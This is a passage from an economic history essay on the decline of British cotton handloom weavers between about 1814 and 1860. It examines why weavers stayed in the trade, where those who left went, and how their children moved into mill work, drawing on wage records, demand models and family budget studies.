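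It is harder to explain why more weavers didn't take building work. Builders' helpers earned so much more that a weaver on 99 pence could have earned more as a labourer even if he had been idle for a third of the year. But we can't infer from that wage how many more labourers builders would have hired. The work also needed strength, and Chapman thought cottage weavers were losing theirs through bad food and hopelessness.

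Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that weavers mostly lacked other opportunities, both in Lancashire and elsewhere. They suggest that enclosure had made it hard to return to farming because it left poor families less common land. Yet they also write that employment grew in a wide range of industries and that the country had no mass unemployment, so weavers almost certainly had some alternatives. The problem may have been that other work could absorb a few weavers, as carters or labourers, but not the whole trade. If only a tenth of east Lancashire's 60,000 weavers had left the loom at once, 6,000 people would have been looking for other work in a district of 150,000, and wages outside weaving would have fallen.

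### Independence and its price

Three historians give more weight to what the weavers wanted. David Landes, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought the trade's slow decline showed the "obstinacy and tenacity of men who were unwilling to trade their independence" for better pay under factory discipline. Eric Hobsbawm thought tens of thousands accepted starvation wages at the loom because they found industrial life intolerable. E. P. Thompson described in more detail what they stood to lose. The whole family worked together at home. Small children wound bobbins, older ones looked for faults or worked a second loom, and the wife wove between her other tasks. They could talk or sing as they worked and eat when they chose. A man who went into the mill became a "hand" and took orders, in a place that people had once associated with pauper children.

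Status mattered even to very poor weavers. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), remarks that a weaver and his wife on the edge of starvation still ranked themselves above a "flunkey" (a domestic servant). Domestic service was the largest source of employment after farming, and he counts servants among the groups whose food and dress improved slightly during the period. A family that would not consider service ruled out one of the larger alternatives to weaving.

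Independence also let a weaver at home take work from another manufacturer if the first one treated him badly. Factory owners were said to have agreed not to hire anyone who had left another mill in the area, which would have made it hard for a weaver who tried one mill and hated it to move to another.

In the rule, all this belongs in v, but its size is hard to estimate. The closest thing to a test is the supervised handloom sheds, where weavers used the same kind of loom as cottagers. Chapman states that weavers in the sheds earned more than cottage weavers, and *The Industrial Revolution* describes them as having little to complain of. A cottager who turned down a place in such a shed was giving up earnings to keep his independence. But part of the difference in earnings had other causes. Employers could choose the best workers for their sheds, and weavers there did not lose hours and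 days, as cottagers did, waiting for a foreman to hand out yarn and inspect cloth. It is also unknown how often cottagers turned such places down.

Working hours explain much of the weavers' reluctance to enter the mills in the early years. In the Oldham record, a handloom weaver earned 9 shillings (108 pence) for 63 hours in 1820, or 1.7 pence an hour. A factory worker on Wood's average of 124 pence a week, in a mill that ran for 13 hours a day, earned 1.6 pence an hour. Moving to the mill would have meant working fifteen more hours a week for another sixteen pence. Many people with no special attachment to the loom would refuse that offer. Hours cannot explain why weavers stayed by 1833, when the same 63 hours brought only 4s 6d, less than a penny an hour, while factory workers' real wages had changed little since 1820.

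Independence is also unlikely to be the main reason weavers stayed, because they would have had to value it more and more as their pay fell. With a factory wage of 124 pence, the young weaver of 1820 would stay if v, the value he put on independence, was at least about 25 pence. By 1830 his earnings were down to 75 pence, so with the same factory wage he would stay only if v was at least about 49 pence, or two-thirds of his earnings. Some proud men may have valued independence that highly, but it is hard to believe that 200,000 people did, when many of them could not feed their children properly. It is more plausible that most of them could not get work at 124 pence.

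Weavers also seem to have left the loom readily when they had other work. Murray cites an official estimate that plain linen weaving in the east of Scotland occupied 17,000 people in the summer of 1838 and 22,000 or 23,000 in the winter. About a quarter of the winter weavers evidently had other work in the summer and went back to the loom when it ended. They treated weaving as a job to fall back on and showed little sign of clinging to it as a way of life, though they were linen weavers in a partly rural district and may have differed from the cotton weavers of Lancashire.

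Thompson's own account allows for this. He thought weavers resisted the power-loom sheds "until poverty broke down all defences", which implies that they gave up income to stay independent and that many eventually became too poor to continue. This is more convincing than Landes's appeal to obstinacy. It fits the early 1820s well, when the mill offered a man a little more money for much longer hours. In the 1830s, the shortage of jobs and poverty itself explain most of why weavers stayed.

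### Too poor to leave

Chapman reports that some cotton weavers could have moved to linen but did not, because they could not spare the few days it took to learn the new work or the 20 shillings it cost to refit a loom. He calls the sum trifling, and by the rule it was, since a weaver who gained 25 pence a week from the change would have recovered it in ten weeks. But the rule works only if a weaver can pay the whole cost at once and earn it back later. In 1833, 20 shillings was more than two and a half weeks of what the Colne family had left to live on, and they would also have earned nothing while learning the new work.

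Falling pay increased the gain from leaving, but it also used up the savings that would have paid for the move. By 1826, according to the Open University, many weavers in east Lancashire had sold nearly all their furniture and household goods. A family in that state might know it would be better off in another trade and still be unable to afford the move.

Poverty did not stop everyone from leaving cotton, since whole villages switched to linen. But linen did not always pay much better. *The Industrial Revolution* notes that linen and silk weaving were both overcrowded with people from similar trades. The work that was easiest for cotton weavers to learn was also the easiest for other displaced weavers, so it soon paid badly for the same reason that cotton did.

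Debt kept some weavers from leaving. Manufacturers advanced them money, and Chapman writes that a number became "irretrievably bound" to their masters as a result. A debt that fell due when a weaver left would be part of c, the cost of moving. It would also make a rate cut hard for him to refuse, since his creditor also set the rate. Chapman gives no figures and presents debt as the misfortune of some weavers, so it probably explains individual cases better than the behaviour of the trade.

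### Poor relief

Parishes gave relief to many handloom weavers who were in work. In east Lancashire, the Open University reports, many relied on it to top up their earnings even in the comparatively good times of the late 1810s and early 1820s. Such relief can discourage people from leaving the trade. If a parish topped up a weaver's earnings from 99 pence a week to 110, the gain from moving to a job at 124 pence would fall from 25 pence to 14. Relief might also help manufacturers to cut rates, because weavers could survive on lower pay. Lord Liverpool's government refused aid in 1826 partly on the grounds that employers would respond by paying lower wages.

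The argument is sound but limited, because relief seems to have been too meagre and uneven to keep a quarter of a million people at the loom. Central government gave almost no help in the slump of 1825–27, and weavers' rates still fell. Many weavers did not seek parish relief at all. The Select Committee on Emigration, which Chapman cites, found that "honest pride and shame" stopped some of the most distressed from applying, and that people in remote places went undiscovered until they were dying of want and disease. Country weavers with small farms sometimes had to pay poor rates, which supported neighbours who had only their looms.

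In the worst years, relief and charity kept people alive. Chapman quotes an official judgement that whole districts escaped famine only through parish funds, private gifts and a collection made under a letter from the King. In that sense relief helped people stay in weaving, as it would have in any trade. There is no good evidence that weavers turned down better work to keep receiving relief.

### Old weavers and the hope of recovery

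W. E. Hickson, an assistant commissioner who reported on the trade in 1840, believed that the young men were either earning better wages or leaving. He thought the old deserved the most pity. They had stayed on "in hope of better times" until their sight and limbs began to fail, and their children had married and gone away, leaving nobody to help at the loom or add to their earnings. This was one man's summary, written well after the worst fall in pay, but it agrees with Chapman's remark that the most alert weavers had already gone.

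Age helps explain who stayed, but only partly because older weavers had fewer working years left to recover the cost of moving. Under the rule, an extra 25 pence a week repays a £5 move in 48 weeks, so even a man of sixty would usually gain by going if he could get the job. He probably could not, because mills and builders had little use for a man who could barely throw a shuttle, so he could earn almost nothing outside weaving. At home he could work slowly and rest when he needed to. Because manufacturers paid by the piece, he could go on earning a little long after an employer paying by the day would have dismissed him.

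The hope that Hickson mentions was reasonable for a long time. An Oldham weaver who sold his loom in the slump of 1817 would have missed a rise in pay of more than half over the next two years. Weavers could not have known then that the next recovery would be much weaker. There was also no single moment in the decline that forced them to decide whether to leave. John Fielden, a manufacturer on the 1835 committee who wanted a legal minimum wage, wrote that most of the distressed weavers were fully employed. Their employers kept giving them yarn and paid a little less for the cloth each time trade turned down. Because they still had work, weavers whose rate had dropped by sixpence could work later into the evening and put off looking for another job.

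### What happened when everyone worked longer

Many weavers worked longer hours as rates fell. In the golden age, by some accounts, they worked about four days a week. By the 1830s they were generally thought to work 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week, and Fielden also wrote of 16-hour days. The weaver whose case Maxwell described to the Commons was working two hours a day more in 1834 than in 1797, for about a fifth of the pay. If his day had gone from ten hours to twelve, his hourly pay had fallen by about 83 per cent.

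The highest figures probably describe the worst-paid weavers in weeks when they had all the yarn they could use. In the slump of 1825–27, perhaps half to three-quarters of the weavers in east Lancashire had too little work or none. But enough different people reported longer hours, including the more critical commissioners who followed up Fielden's claims, that the general change is not in doubt.

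For a single family, working longer hours was a sensible response to a lower rate. One household's extra cloth was far too small a part of the market to affect the price. But when most weavers did the same, the extra cloth could be sold only at a lower price, which reduced the piece rate further.

A small model gives the size of the effect. Let r be the piece rate and Q the amount of cloth woven by hand, and suppose that the amount manufacturers want is

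Q = A / r²

where A measures the strength of demand. This is demand with an elasticity of 2, meaning that a 1 per cent cut in the rate raises the amount wanted by about 2 per cent. Now let demand weaken, so that A falls by 10 per cent.

If weavers go on making the same amount of cloth, r has to fall in proportion to the square root of A, which is about 5 per cent. Their earnings fall by 5 per cent too. If instead every weaver works as long as it takes to keep earnings the same, total earnings E = r × Q stay fixed. Putting this into the demand equation gives

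r = A / E

and the rate falls by the full 10 per cent. Longer hours have doubled the cut. A weaver who saw the first 5 per cent cut might have thought that working 5 per cent longer would make up for it. Because everyone else reasoned in the same way, it took 11 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the elasticity. If it is 1.5, the same weakening of demand cuts the rate by 19 per cent. If it is 1 or less, weavers cannot protect their earnings, because weaving more does not raise the total that manufacturers pay for weaving. An elasticity of 2 may well be too high. In the printer's cloth of Allen's calculations, the weaver's pay was at most about a third of the price, so a 10 per cent cut in the rate made the cloth only about 3 per cent cheaper. With an elasticity of 2, buyers would have had to respond by ordering a fifth more cloth, which would have required them to be very sensitive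 to price. A lower elasticity may be why weavers in the 1820s and 1830s worked much longer and still took home less.

Longer hours worsened the fall in rates but were not its main cause. If the elasticity of demand were 2, raising output by 20 per cent would lower the rate by about 9 per cent, and doubling output would lower it by 29 per cent, but piece rates at Bolton fell by 81 per cent. The weavers also started working longer because rates were already falling.

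A weaver who saw all this could do little about it alone. If he worked less, he would lose income without changing the rate. If he refused a low rate, a neighbour would usually take the yarn, and a family that went more than three weeks without paid work was in danger of starving. In some branches, the work would have gone to the mill. *The Industrial Revolution* quotes an investigator named Symons, who reported in 1839 that power looms could already weave many of the fabrics still made by hand, and that only the "exceedingly low rate of wages" kept that work with the handloom.

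## Who left the trade, and where did they go?

Wood estimated that the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain fell from about 240,000 in 1830 to 43,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. Old age and ordinary deaths could account for about half of the fall up to 1845, since few young people were taking up the loom. Most of the others probably went into mills, mines, building and railway work. Assisted emigration took very few, and nobody has measured how many weavers died early because they were poor. These shares are rough, because no one at the time kept track of where former weavers went.

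### How fast did the trade shrink?

Wood's figures are a better guide to the scale of the decline than to its timing. They fall by about 13,000 a year from 1833 to 1845 and by about 3,300 a year from then until 1860, with almost no variation. Trades do not shrink so evenly through booms and slumps. Wood probably had good evidence for only a few years and estimated the rest by drawing straight lines between them.

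W. E. Hickson, the assistant commissioner, thought the decline had hardly begun by 1840. He had visited a mill at Mottram where 620 power looms ran in one room 125 yards long, and he was surprised that hand weavers had any work left. Yet everyone he asked told him the number of cotton handlooms was "almost as great as at any former period" (quoted in *The Industrial Revolution*). He concluded that the power loom had created a market for nearly all the cloth it made. Wood's estimate for 1840, however, is 123,000, about half the peak.

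Hickson relied on what people said, but a Scottish count partly supports him. Murray reports 84,560 working handlooms in Scotland in 1838, more than 42,000 of them weaving cotton. Cleland had listed about 32,000 handlooms working for Glasgow manufacturers in 1831. The two counts cover different areas, so they do not measure a change, but they hardly suggest a collapse. Over the same seven years, Wood's figure for Britain falls by more than a third. Either weavers in Lancashire left much faster than weavers in Scotland, or Wood's figures start to fall too early.

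Historians also disagree about when the trade ended. Bythell writes in *The labour force* (2011), a chapter of his 1969 book, that cotton hand weavers had "effectively vanished" by the late 1840s. In *The Last Shift* (1993), Timmins links the start of the decline in Lancashire to the upturn in trade in the mid-1830s and follows the survivors well into the Victorian period. He looks to the cloth they wove and their families' income to explain why they lasted.

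Some handloom weavers stayed in the trade into the second half of the nineteenth century. In 1851, 29 of them lived in 15 dwellings at Wagtail, on the edge of Blackburn, according to the local history site Cottontown. Hand weaving was also well established that year at nearby Mile End, a settlement of more than 60 cottages, and a few weavers worked there until the end of the century. A building club had built some of the Mile End cottages between 1817 and about 1830, when piece rates had already fallen a long way. Preston History's *Social and Political Leadership in Preston 1820-60* finds that small manufacturers in Preston were still putting out work to hand weavers in the 1850s.

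Hand weaving had stopped being a mass occupation by 1850, as Bythell argues, but Timmins is right that it remained an important one in particular places. Even on Wood's figures, the trade still had between 43,000 and 60,000 people in the late 1840s, so "vanished" is too strong, though a few dozen households at Blackburn don't change the national picture much.

The figures disagree partly because people counted different things. Murray's figures are for looms, which could stand idle or serve two people in turn, while Wood's are for weavers. Some totals cover cotton alone and others include linen, wool and silk. Many people wove for only part of the year or alongside farming. A census entry of "cotton weaver" doesn't show which kind of loom the person used. The Preston manufacturers often had only an office or a warehouse, so a survey of mills would have missed them and their weavers.

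### How much could age and death explain?

The number of weavers changed each year according to a simple sum:

change in number = recruits − deaths − retirements − changes of job − emigrants

A trade can therefore shrink without anyone changing jobs. If we again assume that weavers worked for forty years, and that nobody joined the trade after 1830, age and ordinary death would have reduced the 240,000 weavers by 6,000 each year.

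| Year | Wood's estimate | Weavers of 1830 still at the loom if only age and ordinary death removed them |
|---|---|---|
| 1830 | 240,000 | 240,000 |
| 1835 | 188,000 | 210,000 |
| 1840 | 123,000 | 180,000 |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 150,000 |
| 1850 | 43,000 | 120,000 |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 60,000 |

By Wood's estimates, the trade had lost 180,000 people by 1845. Old age and ordinary death account for 90,000 of them. The other 90,000 must have changed jobs, emigrated, given up paid work or died early. If a weaver's working life was only thirty years, this second group shrinks to 60,000. Some people still took up weaving after 1830, and each of them adds to the number who must have left.

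Between 1845 and 1860, Wood's figure for the number of handloom weavers fell by another 50,000. If most of the young had already left, as Hickson believed, age and death could explain nearly all of this decline.

The dispute over dates therefore affects the answer to where the weavers went. A trade that stops recruiting altogether takes forty years to disappear through ageing alone. The more weavers Timmins's evidence places in the 1850s and 1860s, the fewer need to have found other work. If Hickson was right about 1840 and Bythell about the late 1840s, well over 100,000 people must have left the trade within a few years, which would have been remarkable.

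Acemoglu and Johnson write that a smaller number of power-loom workers displaced several hundred thousand weavers. This is a fair description of the trade as a whole, but many of those weavers kept weaving until they died, and nobody took over their looms.

Few weavers retired in the modern sense. *The Industrial Revolution* reprints Hickson's description of old people who could not stop until they "leave the world and the trade together". It was probably common for a married woman to give up her loom once a husband or child brought home a mill wage, but this does not appear in the figures.

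### Did poverty kill weavers early?

E. P. Thompson argued that the handloom weavers disappeared largely through death. In the Open University's summary of his argument, some died naturally and had no successors, while others died early because of their poverty. The sum above supports the first claim well. The second is much harder to judge, and the Open University notes that researchers have collected surprisingly little data on it.

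The best evidence that weaving families died young comes from east Lancashire in the slump of 1825–27. Parish records show many deaths among children, teenagers and people in their twenties, starting at the beginning of 1826 and continuing for months. With so many families out of work and living on oatmeal and water, hunger very likely killed some people. But this is one district in one of the worst slumps of the century. Showing that weaving families died younger in general would require comparing them with neighbours of the same age in other trades, in good years as well as bad.

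Early deaths are unlikely to explain most of the decline. If they accounted for all 90,000 of the unexplained departures between 1830 and 1845, an extra 6,000 weavers would have died each year, or 4 per cent of a trade that averaged about 150,000 people. Ordinary deaths took perhaps 1 or 2 per cent of working-age adults a year, so weavers would have had to die at three times the usual rate or more for fifteen years, and contemporaries would have noticed. An excess of 1 per cent a year is quite possible. It would have killed more than 20,000 weavers, but that is only about an eighth of the fall in numbers.

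Part of the difficulty lies in the records. The standard burial form that parishes used from 1813 had spaces for a person's name, home and age but not their trade. Death certificates recorded occupations from 1837, so historians could test Thompson's claim for the years when the trade shrank fastest. The earlier slumps of 1817 and 1826 will probably always be harder to study.

### Finer work and other cloths

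Weavers who wanted to stay at the loom did best by moving into work that the power loom could not yet do. The commissioners of 1839 and after divided hand weavers into four classes, according to whether their work needed unusual strength, unusual skill, both or neither. Chapman reports that the two classes with unusual skill still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, roughly three or four times the average for the trade in 1830.

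Strength without skill gave weavers less protection. Linen weaving was heavy enough to keep women out, according to *The Industrial Revolution*, but it was still overcrowded. A strong man could move from one heavy cloth to another fairly quickly, whereas skill took years to acquire.

In 1840 people doubted that a machine would ever weave cloths that sold in small quantities or changed quickly with fashion, such as Paisley shawls. By Murray's figures, the south of Scotland had 51,060 handlooms in 1839, of which 7,860 wove fancy muslins, silk gauzes and similar goods, while about 7,750 weavers made shawls and the like. Such work supported less than a third of the trade even in this region, which specialised in fancy cloth, and the share in Lancashire was probably lower.

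These jobs suited people who already had the skill, or who had good eyesight and were young enough to learn it. Workers also had to live near a town such as Paisley or Bolton, where manufacturers gave out the work, and those still learning needed savings to live on. Few plain weavers met these conditions by the 1830s. The jobs were also only a temporary refuge, because power looms kept improving and could weave finer and finer cloth.

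Other hand weavers, such as those who made blue and white striped and checked cotton for export, stayed in the trade only because they worked for low pay. They add to the number of weavers in the later counts, but they were still poor.

Some cotton weavers could move to other fibres. Dunfermline, which specialised in patterned linen tablecloths, grew rapidly from 1,000 looms in 1813 to 3,700 in 1837, but that was only 2,700 more looms, and the work was difficult. Silk weaving was easy to learn and therefore already crowded. Wool weavers from Essex, Suffolk and Norfolk had taken it up when their own industry moved to Yorkshire, and the silk trade had been in great difficulty since Parliament removed its protection from foreign competition in 1824.

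Weavers moved long distances to keep their trade. Chapman reports that in about 1780, when cotton was driving wool out of Oldham, many of the town's woollen weavers moved to Bradford in Wiltshire. Sixty years later the wool trade was moving in the opposite direction, and *The Industrial Revolution* describes migration from the West of England to Yorkshire as still under way. Both groups could go to a district where their skill was in demand, but plain cotton weavers in the 1830s had no comparable place to go.

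### Into the mill

Turner reports in *The Decline of the Handloom Weaver* that a weaver minding four power looms in 1839 earned about 17 shillings for a 69-hour week, with men and women paid alike. That is nearly 3 pence an hour, about three and a half times the Oldham hand weaver's hourly earnings in 1833. Most people in the early mills couldn't manage four looms. Allen's model uses a wage of 11 shillings for a weaver with two, which was still more than plain hand weaving paid by then.

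Hand weavers needed almost no savings to move to a mill, since the owner supplied the loom. Age, sex and distance mattered more. Employers preferred women and young people, and a family in a remote hamlet had to move house or send someone to lodge in town. The wives, daughters and younger sons who had been weaving at home, a large part of the trade, were best placed to make the change. An older man would have found it much harder, though by 1839 an employer could hire him for the same pay as a woman.

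By Leonard Horner's count, mills in his district added at least 69,000 power looms in the ten years to 1845. At two to four looms per weaver, this created an estimated 17,000 to 35,000 jobs. Former hand weavers could not have taken all of them, because they were competing with young people who had never woven at home. Mills outside the district and other kinds of factory work added more openings. The mills probably took a substantial minority of those who left the handloom early, perhaps close to half.

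A few weavers had an easier transition. In the West of England wool trade, manufacturers had put handlooms into sheds beside their mills, and *The Industrial Revolution* says that the mills apparently absorbed these weavers as power looms arrived. They already worked fixed hours under an employer who knew them, whereas most cotton weavers had no employer with a reason to keep them on.

### Building, mines and railways

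Allen finds that by the middle of the century building labourers earned three to four times as much as hand weavers. Coal mines also paid much better than weaving, and they were close to many of the weaving towns. From the 1830s railway construction offered work too. It employed about a quarter of a million men at its peak in 1847, and its labourers earned roughly 15 to 24 shillings a week over that decade.

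These jobs were open to men who were young, strong and willing to leave home. They required little training, and a man needed only enough savings to cover food and lodging until his first wages. Women could rarely get them, and men weakened by years of poor food might not have the strength to keep them. Railway work was also unsteady, since most of the jobs that existed in 1847 had gone by 1850.

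The number of weavers who took such work is unknown. The census recorded people's current occupations but not their previous ones, so a former weaver digging a cutting appears as a labourer. Indirect evidence suggests that weavers left more when other employers were hiring than when their own pay was at its lowest. The Select Committee on Emigration wrote in 1827 that, until the slump, the growth of the cotton trade had for some time absorbed nearly everyone whom the power loom put out of work. Timmins dates the decline to the upturn of the mid-1830s, which fits this pattern well.

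### Emigration

In 1827 the committee thought that a revival of trade was unlikely to bring back the hand weavers' work, and that nearly every other occupation was already full. It expected relief to keep people alive for a while but leave them in the same position, so it recommended paying for families to settle in Britain's North American colonies. A charity, the Manufacturers' Relief Committee, offered £25,000 if others provided £50,000.

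The committee was most concerned about weavers in scattered hamlets who leased a few acres at a high rent, which they had paid partly from their weaving income. These weavers were sensible candidates for emigration because they knew how to work land and could no longer afford the rent once weaving failed. Weavers in town cellars were as poor but had less to offer as settlers.

The £75,000 would have moved just over 1,200 families, or between 6,000 and 7,000 people. The cost was about £62 a family, nearly four years' earnings for an average weaver in 1830, so hardly any family could have paid it without help. If each family had two or three weavers, the plan would have removed between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the trade. Moving a tenth of the weavers would have cost between £500,000 and £750,000. Parliament never adopted a scheme close to that size.

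Scottish weavers had already formed their own emigration societies around Glasgow and in Lanarkshire, and in 1820 and 1821 nearly 3,000 men, women and children went to Upper Canada, now Ontario. The government gave each family 100 acres and advanced £10 a head, but the emigrants had to raise the fare, with some help from public subscriptions, so the poorest could not go. Those who went gained land instead of a wage, after some years of clearing forest. The departures made no visible difference to Cleland's counts of Glasgow's handlooms.

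Other weavers paid their own way to America or went with help from relatives. Nobody knows how many did, but total emigration was certainly larger than the number the schemes assisted. The committee's pessimism about work at home was partly wrong. It was writing at the end of a deep slump, and within ten years mills and railways were hiring on a scale it had not expected.

### The people left behind

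When some weavers leave a crowded trade, pay should rise for the rest. In the demand model used earlier for longer hours, cutting cloth output by a tenth raises the piece rate by about 5 per cent. There is little sign that pay rose this way in plain cotton. The remaining weavers could work longer to make up the lost output, and power looms could already weave much of it if hand rates rose.

The young and the alert also tended to leave first, which could lower average earnings without any change in individual pay. Suppose that four weavers in a village each earn 100 pence a week and six slower ones each earn 60, for an average of 76 pence. If the four fast weavers leave, the average drops to 60, a fall of 21 per cent. Some of the decline in average earnings during the 1830s may have happened this way. If so, the wage series overstate how much an individual weaver lost in those years.

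But the slower weavers could also actually become worse off. An old couple whose children had gone to the mill had nobody to wind the bobbins or carry the cloth to the manufacturer, so they made less each week. The slower weavers also lost the neighbours most likely to hear of work elsewhere or to stand up to an employer who cut the rate. Manufacturers had less reason to send good yarn to a village where only slow weavers remained. These effects were weaker in the fancy trades, where high pay gave able weavers a reason to stay.

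Poor relief added to the strain, because each township paid for its own poor. The emigration committee reported that the cost of supporting the poorest had impoverished the people just above them, and that some of the smaller ratepayers now needed relief themselves. A weaver who left for a job in another town stopped contributing to his old township, but the old people he left behind still needed support.

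## What work did weavers' children take up?

When hand weaving paid well, most weavers' children probably became weavers too. As piece rates fell, more of them went into the mills, first to spin and later to mind power looms. By about 1840, few young people were learning the handloom. Daughters could often stay in mill work, but many sons had to find other work by eighteen. The children's wages supported some parents who still wove by hand, but the parents' own earnings did not recover.

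### Learning the trade, then leaving it

Children had worked in the family trade for centuries. Carolyn Tuttle, who studies child labour, notes that medieval fathers wove thread spun by their children. In the golden age weaving was an obvious choice for a weaver's child, since a loom was cheap and the work paid well. The number of weavers rose by 70 per cent between 1788 and 1806, more than weavers' own children could have supplied. A trade attracting so many outsiders probably lost few of its own young people.

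This had begun to change by the 1820s. Britain's population grew by about 15 per cent between the censuses of 1821 and 1831. If weaving families had grown at the same rate and all their children had become weavers, the 240,000 weavers of 1820 would have increased to about 276,000 by 1830, even without newcomers. Wood's total for 1830 was still 240,000. His figures are rough, and some adults were also leaving the trade, but the lack of growth suggests that some weavers' children were already going into other work, while many others still learned to weave.

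By 1840, on Hickson's evidence, the young were leaving and the trade was no longer replacing itself.

### What a child's help was worth

A young child at home wound yarn onto bobbins, so that the weaver could spend more of the day weaving. The first helper made the most difference. A second child winding for the same loom added little, and an older child needed another loom to be much use. Whatever extra cloth the family made, it earned only the piece rate on it, so the value of a child's help fell with the rate. A child in a mill brought home a wage that did not depend on the price of hand weaving. In money terms, the family gained by sending the child to the mill when

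w > g × E

where w is the child's weekly mill wage, E is the weaver's weekly earnings without help, and g is the proportion by which the child's help would raise them.

*Through Eyes in the Storm* (Galbi 1996) gives the wages of girls at a spinning mill in Wigan in the early 1830s. A girl earned 1s 9d a week for minding one side of a spinning machine and 3s 6d for minding two. The table combines these wages with the Oldham record of a weaver's earnings for 63 hours' work, on the assumption that the mill would have paid children the same in all three years.

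| | 1814 | 1820 | 1833 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaver's weekly earnings | 13s 9d | 9s | 4s 6d |
| Extra cloth needed to match 1s 9d at the mill | 13% | 19% | 39% |
| Extra cloth needed to match 3s 6d at the mill | 25% | 39% | 78% |

In 1814, a quick child who helped a weaver make a quarter more cloth earned the family as much at home as in the mill. By 1833, the same child would have had to raise the weaver's output by more than three-quarters to match mill wages, which nobody could do by winding bobbins. The gap was wider for teenagers. A fifteen-year-old who wove as much by hand as a grown man would have brought in 4s 6d at Oldham in 1833, compared with Allen's figure of 11 shillings for minding two power looms.

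These sums don't account for why some children stayed at home. Lodgings near the mill could use up most of a young child's wage, and many weavers hated the idea of factory work. But the money was hard to refuse. The Colne family of six had 7s 9d a week left after loom costs in 1833, and one child earning 3s 6d would have added 45 per cent to that, less whatever the child had contributed at home.

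### A weaver's daughter in Wigan

The Wigan wages come from a factory commissioner's 1833 examination of Ellen Hootton, a ten-year-old mill worker, and her mother Mary. Mary wove on a dandy-loom, an improved kind of handloom, in a supervised shed. She earned 5 shillings a week around 1831 and 3 shillings two years later. Twelve pounds of oatmeal, a single person's rent and taxes, and fuel, soap and candles together cost about 4 shillings and 6 pence.

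Ellen's father was also a weaver. He did not live with them but paid 1s 6d a week towards her keep until she was four, then a shilling until she was seven and a half, and then nothing. Galbi suggests that falling piece rates may explain the cuts. According to *Family Response to Economic Decline*, John Lyons's 1989 study of weaving families in Lancashire, rates fell by 33 per cent in 1826, when Ellen was three or four, and by 29 per cent in 1829. They rose in 1827 and 1830, but the 1830 rate was still only 63 per cent of the 1822–23 average.

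Soon after the payments stopped, Mary sent Ellen to the mill. Ellen worked without pay for twenty weeks while she learned, then started at 10½d a week for half a side and worked up to 2s 7½d for a side and a half. Other girls managed two sides, which would have paid more than Mary was earning by then.

Ellen hated the work and ran away many times. Mary brought her back, beat her and asked the overlooker, or foreman, to discipline her. He once tied iron weights to her back and made her walk up and down in front of the other children. The commissioner questioned them because newspapers had reported the punishment. The case was therefore unusually cruel, and a mother on her own had fewer choices than most weaving families. The wages are probably more typical, since the mill paid children by how much machinery they could mind.

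Parents usually collected what their children earned. A seventeen-year-old in Manchester told the inquiry of 1833 that her mother "always has had 'em" when speaking of her wages. Another witness knew of a woman who had borrowed 10 shillings against the future earnings of two children. A poor family could therefore use a child's mill job as security for a loan, which many weavers could no longer do with a loom.

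### Evidence from family budgets

For *The Origins and Expansion of the Male Breadwinner Family*, Horrell and Humphries (1997) collected budgets from 59 sources to study who earned a family's income. They count handloom weavers as outworkers, along with stocking makers, tailors, shoemakers, nailers and others who mostly worked at home. The table gives their results for 1,756 children of outworkers.

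| | 1787–1816 | 1817–39 | 1840–72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children at home with recorded work | 37% | 26% | 29% |
| Children's share of household income | 33% | 28% | 21% |
| Average age at starting work | 11.4 | 10.4 | 11.4 |

Fewer children worked in the middle period, even though weavers' pay was collapsing, partly because more teenagers had left home and the children who remained were younger. Horrell and Humphries infer these departures by comparing the ages of children in the budgets with those of the whole population. They also count only children for whom the source gives earnings or an occupation, so they could easily miss a child who wound bobbins for a parent, because the money came in as part of the parent's piece rate. When such a child went to a mill, the child's work began to appear in the records.

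The budgets are a poor guide to when cotton weavers made the change. Outworkers' real earnings in this sample fell by only 14 per cent between 1806–10 and 1826–30, while cotton handloom weavers had lost more than half of theirs by 1820, so many of the men in the sample must have been in trades that were doing better.

A smaller set of budgets, from surveys of poor households in Lancashire and Cheshire in 1816 and 1817, is closer to the weavers of Lancashire. Of its 296 families, 174 were outworkers. Across all the families, men's earnings levelled off early and fell from about the age of 45. Children provided about a third of family income in the middle years of a marriage, when families had the most people to feed. Ageing weavers therefore already relied on their children's earnings. Once handloom weaving paid so little, the children had to earn that money in other jobs.

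The share of outworkers' wives with recorded work also rose, from 42 per cent in 1816–20 to 54 per cent in 1821–40 and 73 per cent in 1841–45. Horrell and Humphries suggest that families needed the money as piece rates fell, and cite Lyons's study of Lancashire weavers as consistent with this.

### Starting young

Mills hired children but rarely hired their parents. *Child Labor and the Division of Labor* (Galbi, 1997) uses a parliamentary survey of cotton mills in Manchester and Stockport in 1818 and 1819. Of the 7,142 workers, half had started in a mill before they were ten, 78 per cent before they were fourteen, and only 8 per cent at 21 or older.

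This could simply mean that few adults applied, but employers also preferred people who had started young. In 1833 a government inquiry asked 194 cotton-mill managers to compare workers employed "from infancy" with those who started later. Of those who gave an opinion, 84 per cent preferred the early starters. In the 1830s, Poor Law officials helped unemployed families from the south of England to move to the mill towns. The mills took the children, but few if any of the parents got factory jobs, although officials had vouched for their character and many mills were short of workers.

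Parents who kept a ten-year-old at the loom through a slump, hoping for better times, might therefore find five years later that the best chance of mill work had gone. Late starters also earned less. Among the southern families, two years' experience raised the wages of boys aged 11 to 15 by 18 per cent and those of girls by 26 per cent, after allowing for age. Local men of 19 to 21, who had averaged more than ten years in the mills, earned 58 per cent more than migrants of the same age with two years' experience.

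Mills offered more jobs to children even as they came to rely more on adults. The share of Manchester's cotton workers who were under eighteen fell from 47 per cent in 1816–19 to 39 per cent in 1835. Over a slightly longer period, employment in the town's mills grew by 4.9 per cent a year. At that rate, the number of jobs held by people under eighteen would have risen by nearly 90 per cent between the two surveys. Many weavers' children reached working age as these jobs were opening up.

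### Daughters and sons

Girls tended to stay in the mills longer than boys. In 1818, Manchester's cotton mills had about as many girls of eighteen as of thirteen, but only a third to a half as many boys of eighteen as of thirteen. After allowing for the industry's growth, Galbi estimates that 36 to 58 per cent of boys left cotton between those ages.

The best-paid ordinary job in a spinning mill was operating a mule, and the men who did it tried to keep it for their relatives. In 1829 John Doherty, secretary of their Manchester union, proposed that spinners should teach the work only to their own sons and brothers. Mill lists from 1818 and 1819 suggest that families were already favouring their own. Among the boys who assisted male spinners, 14 per cent of those who shared the spinner's surname were over sixteen, compared with 7 per cent of the rest. Only 73 boys shared the spinner's surname,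 so the difference is not very reliable. A weaver's son would normally have been among the rest, working for a spinner who did not want to train him as a spinner.

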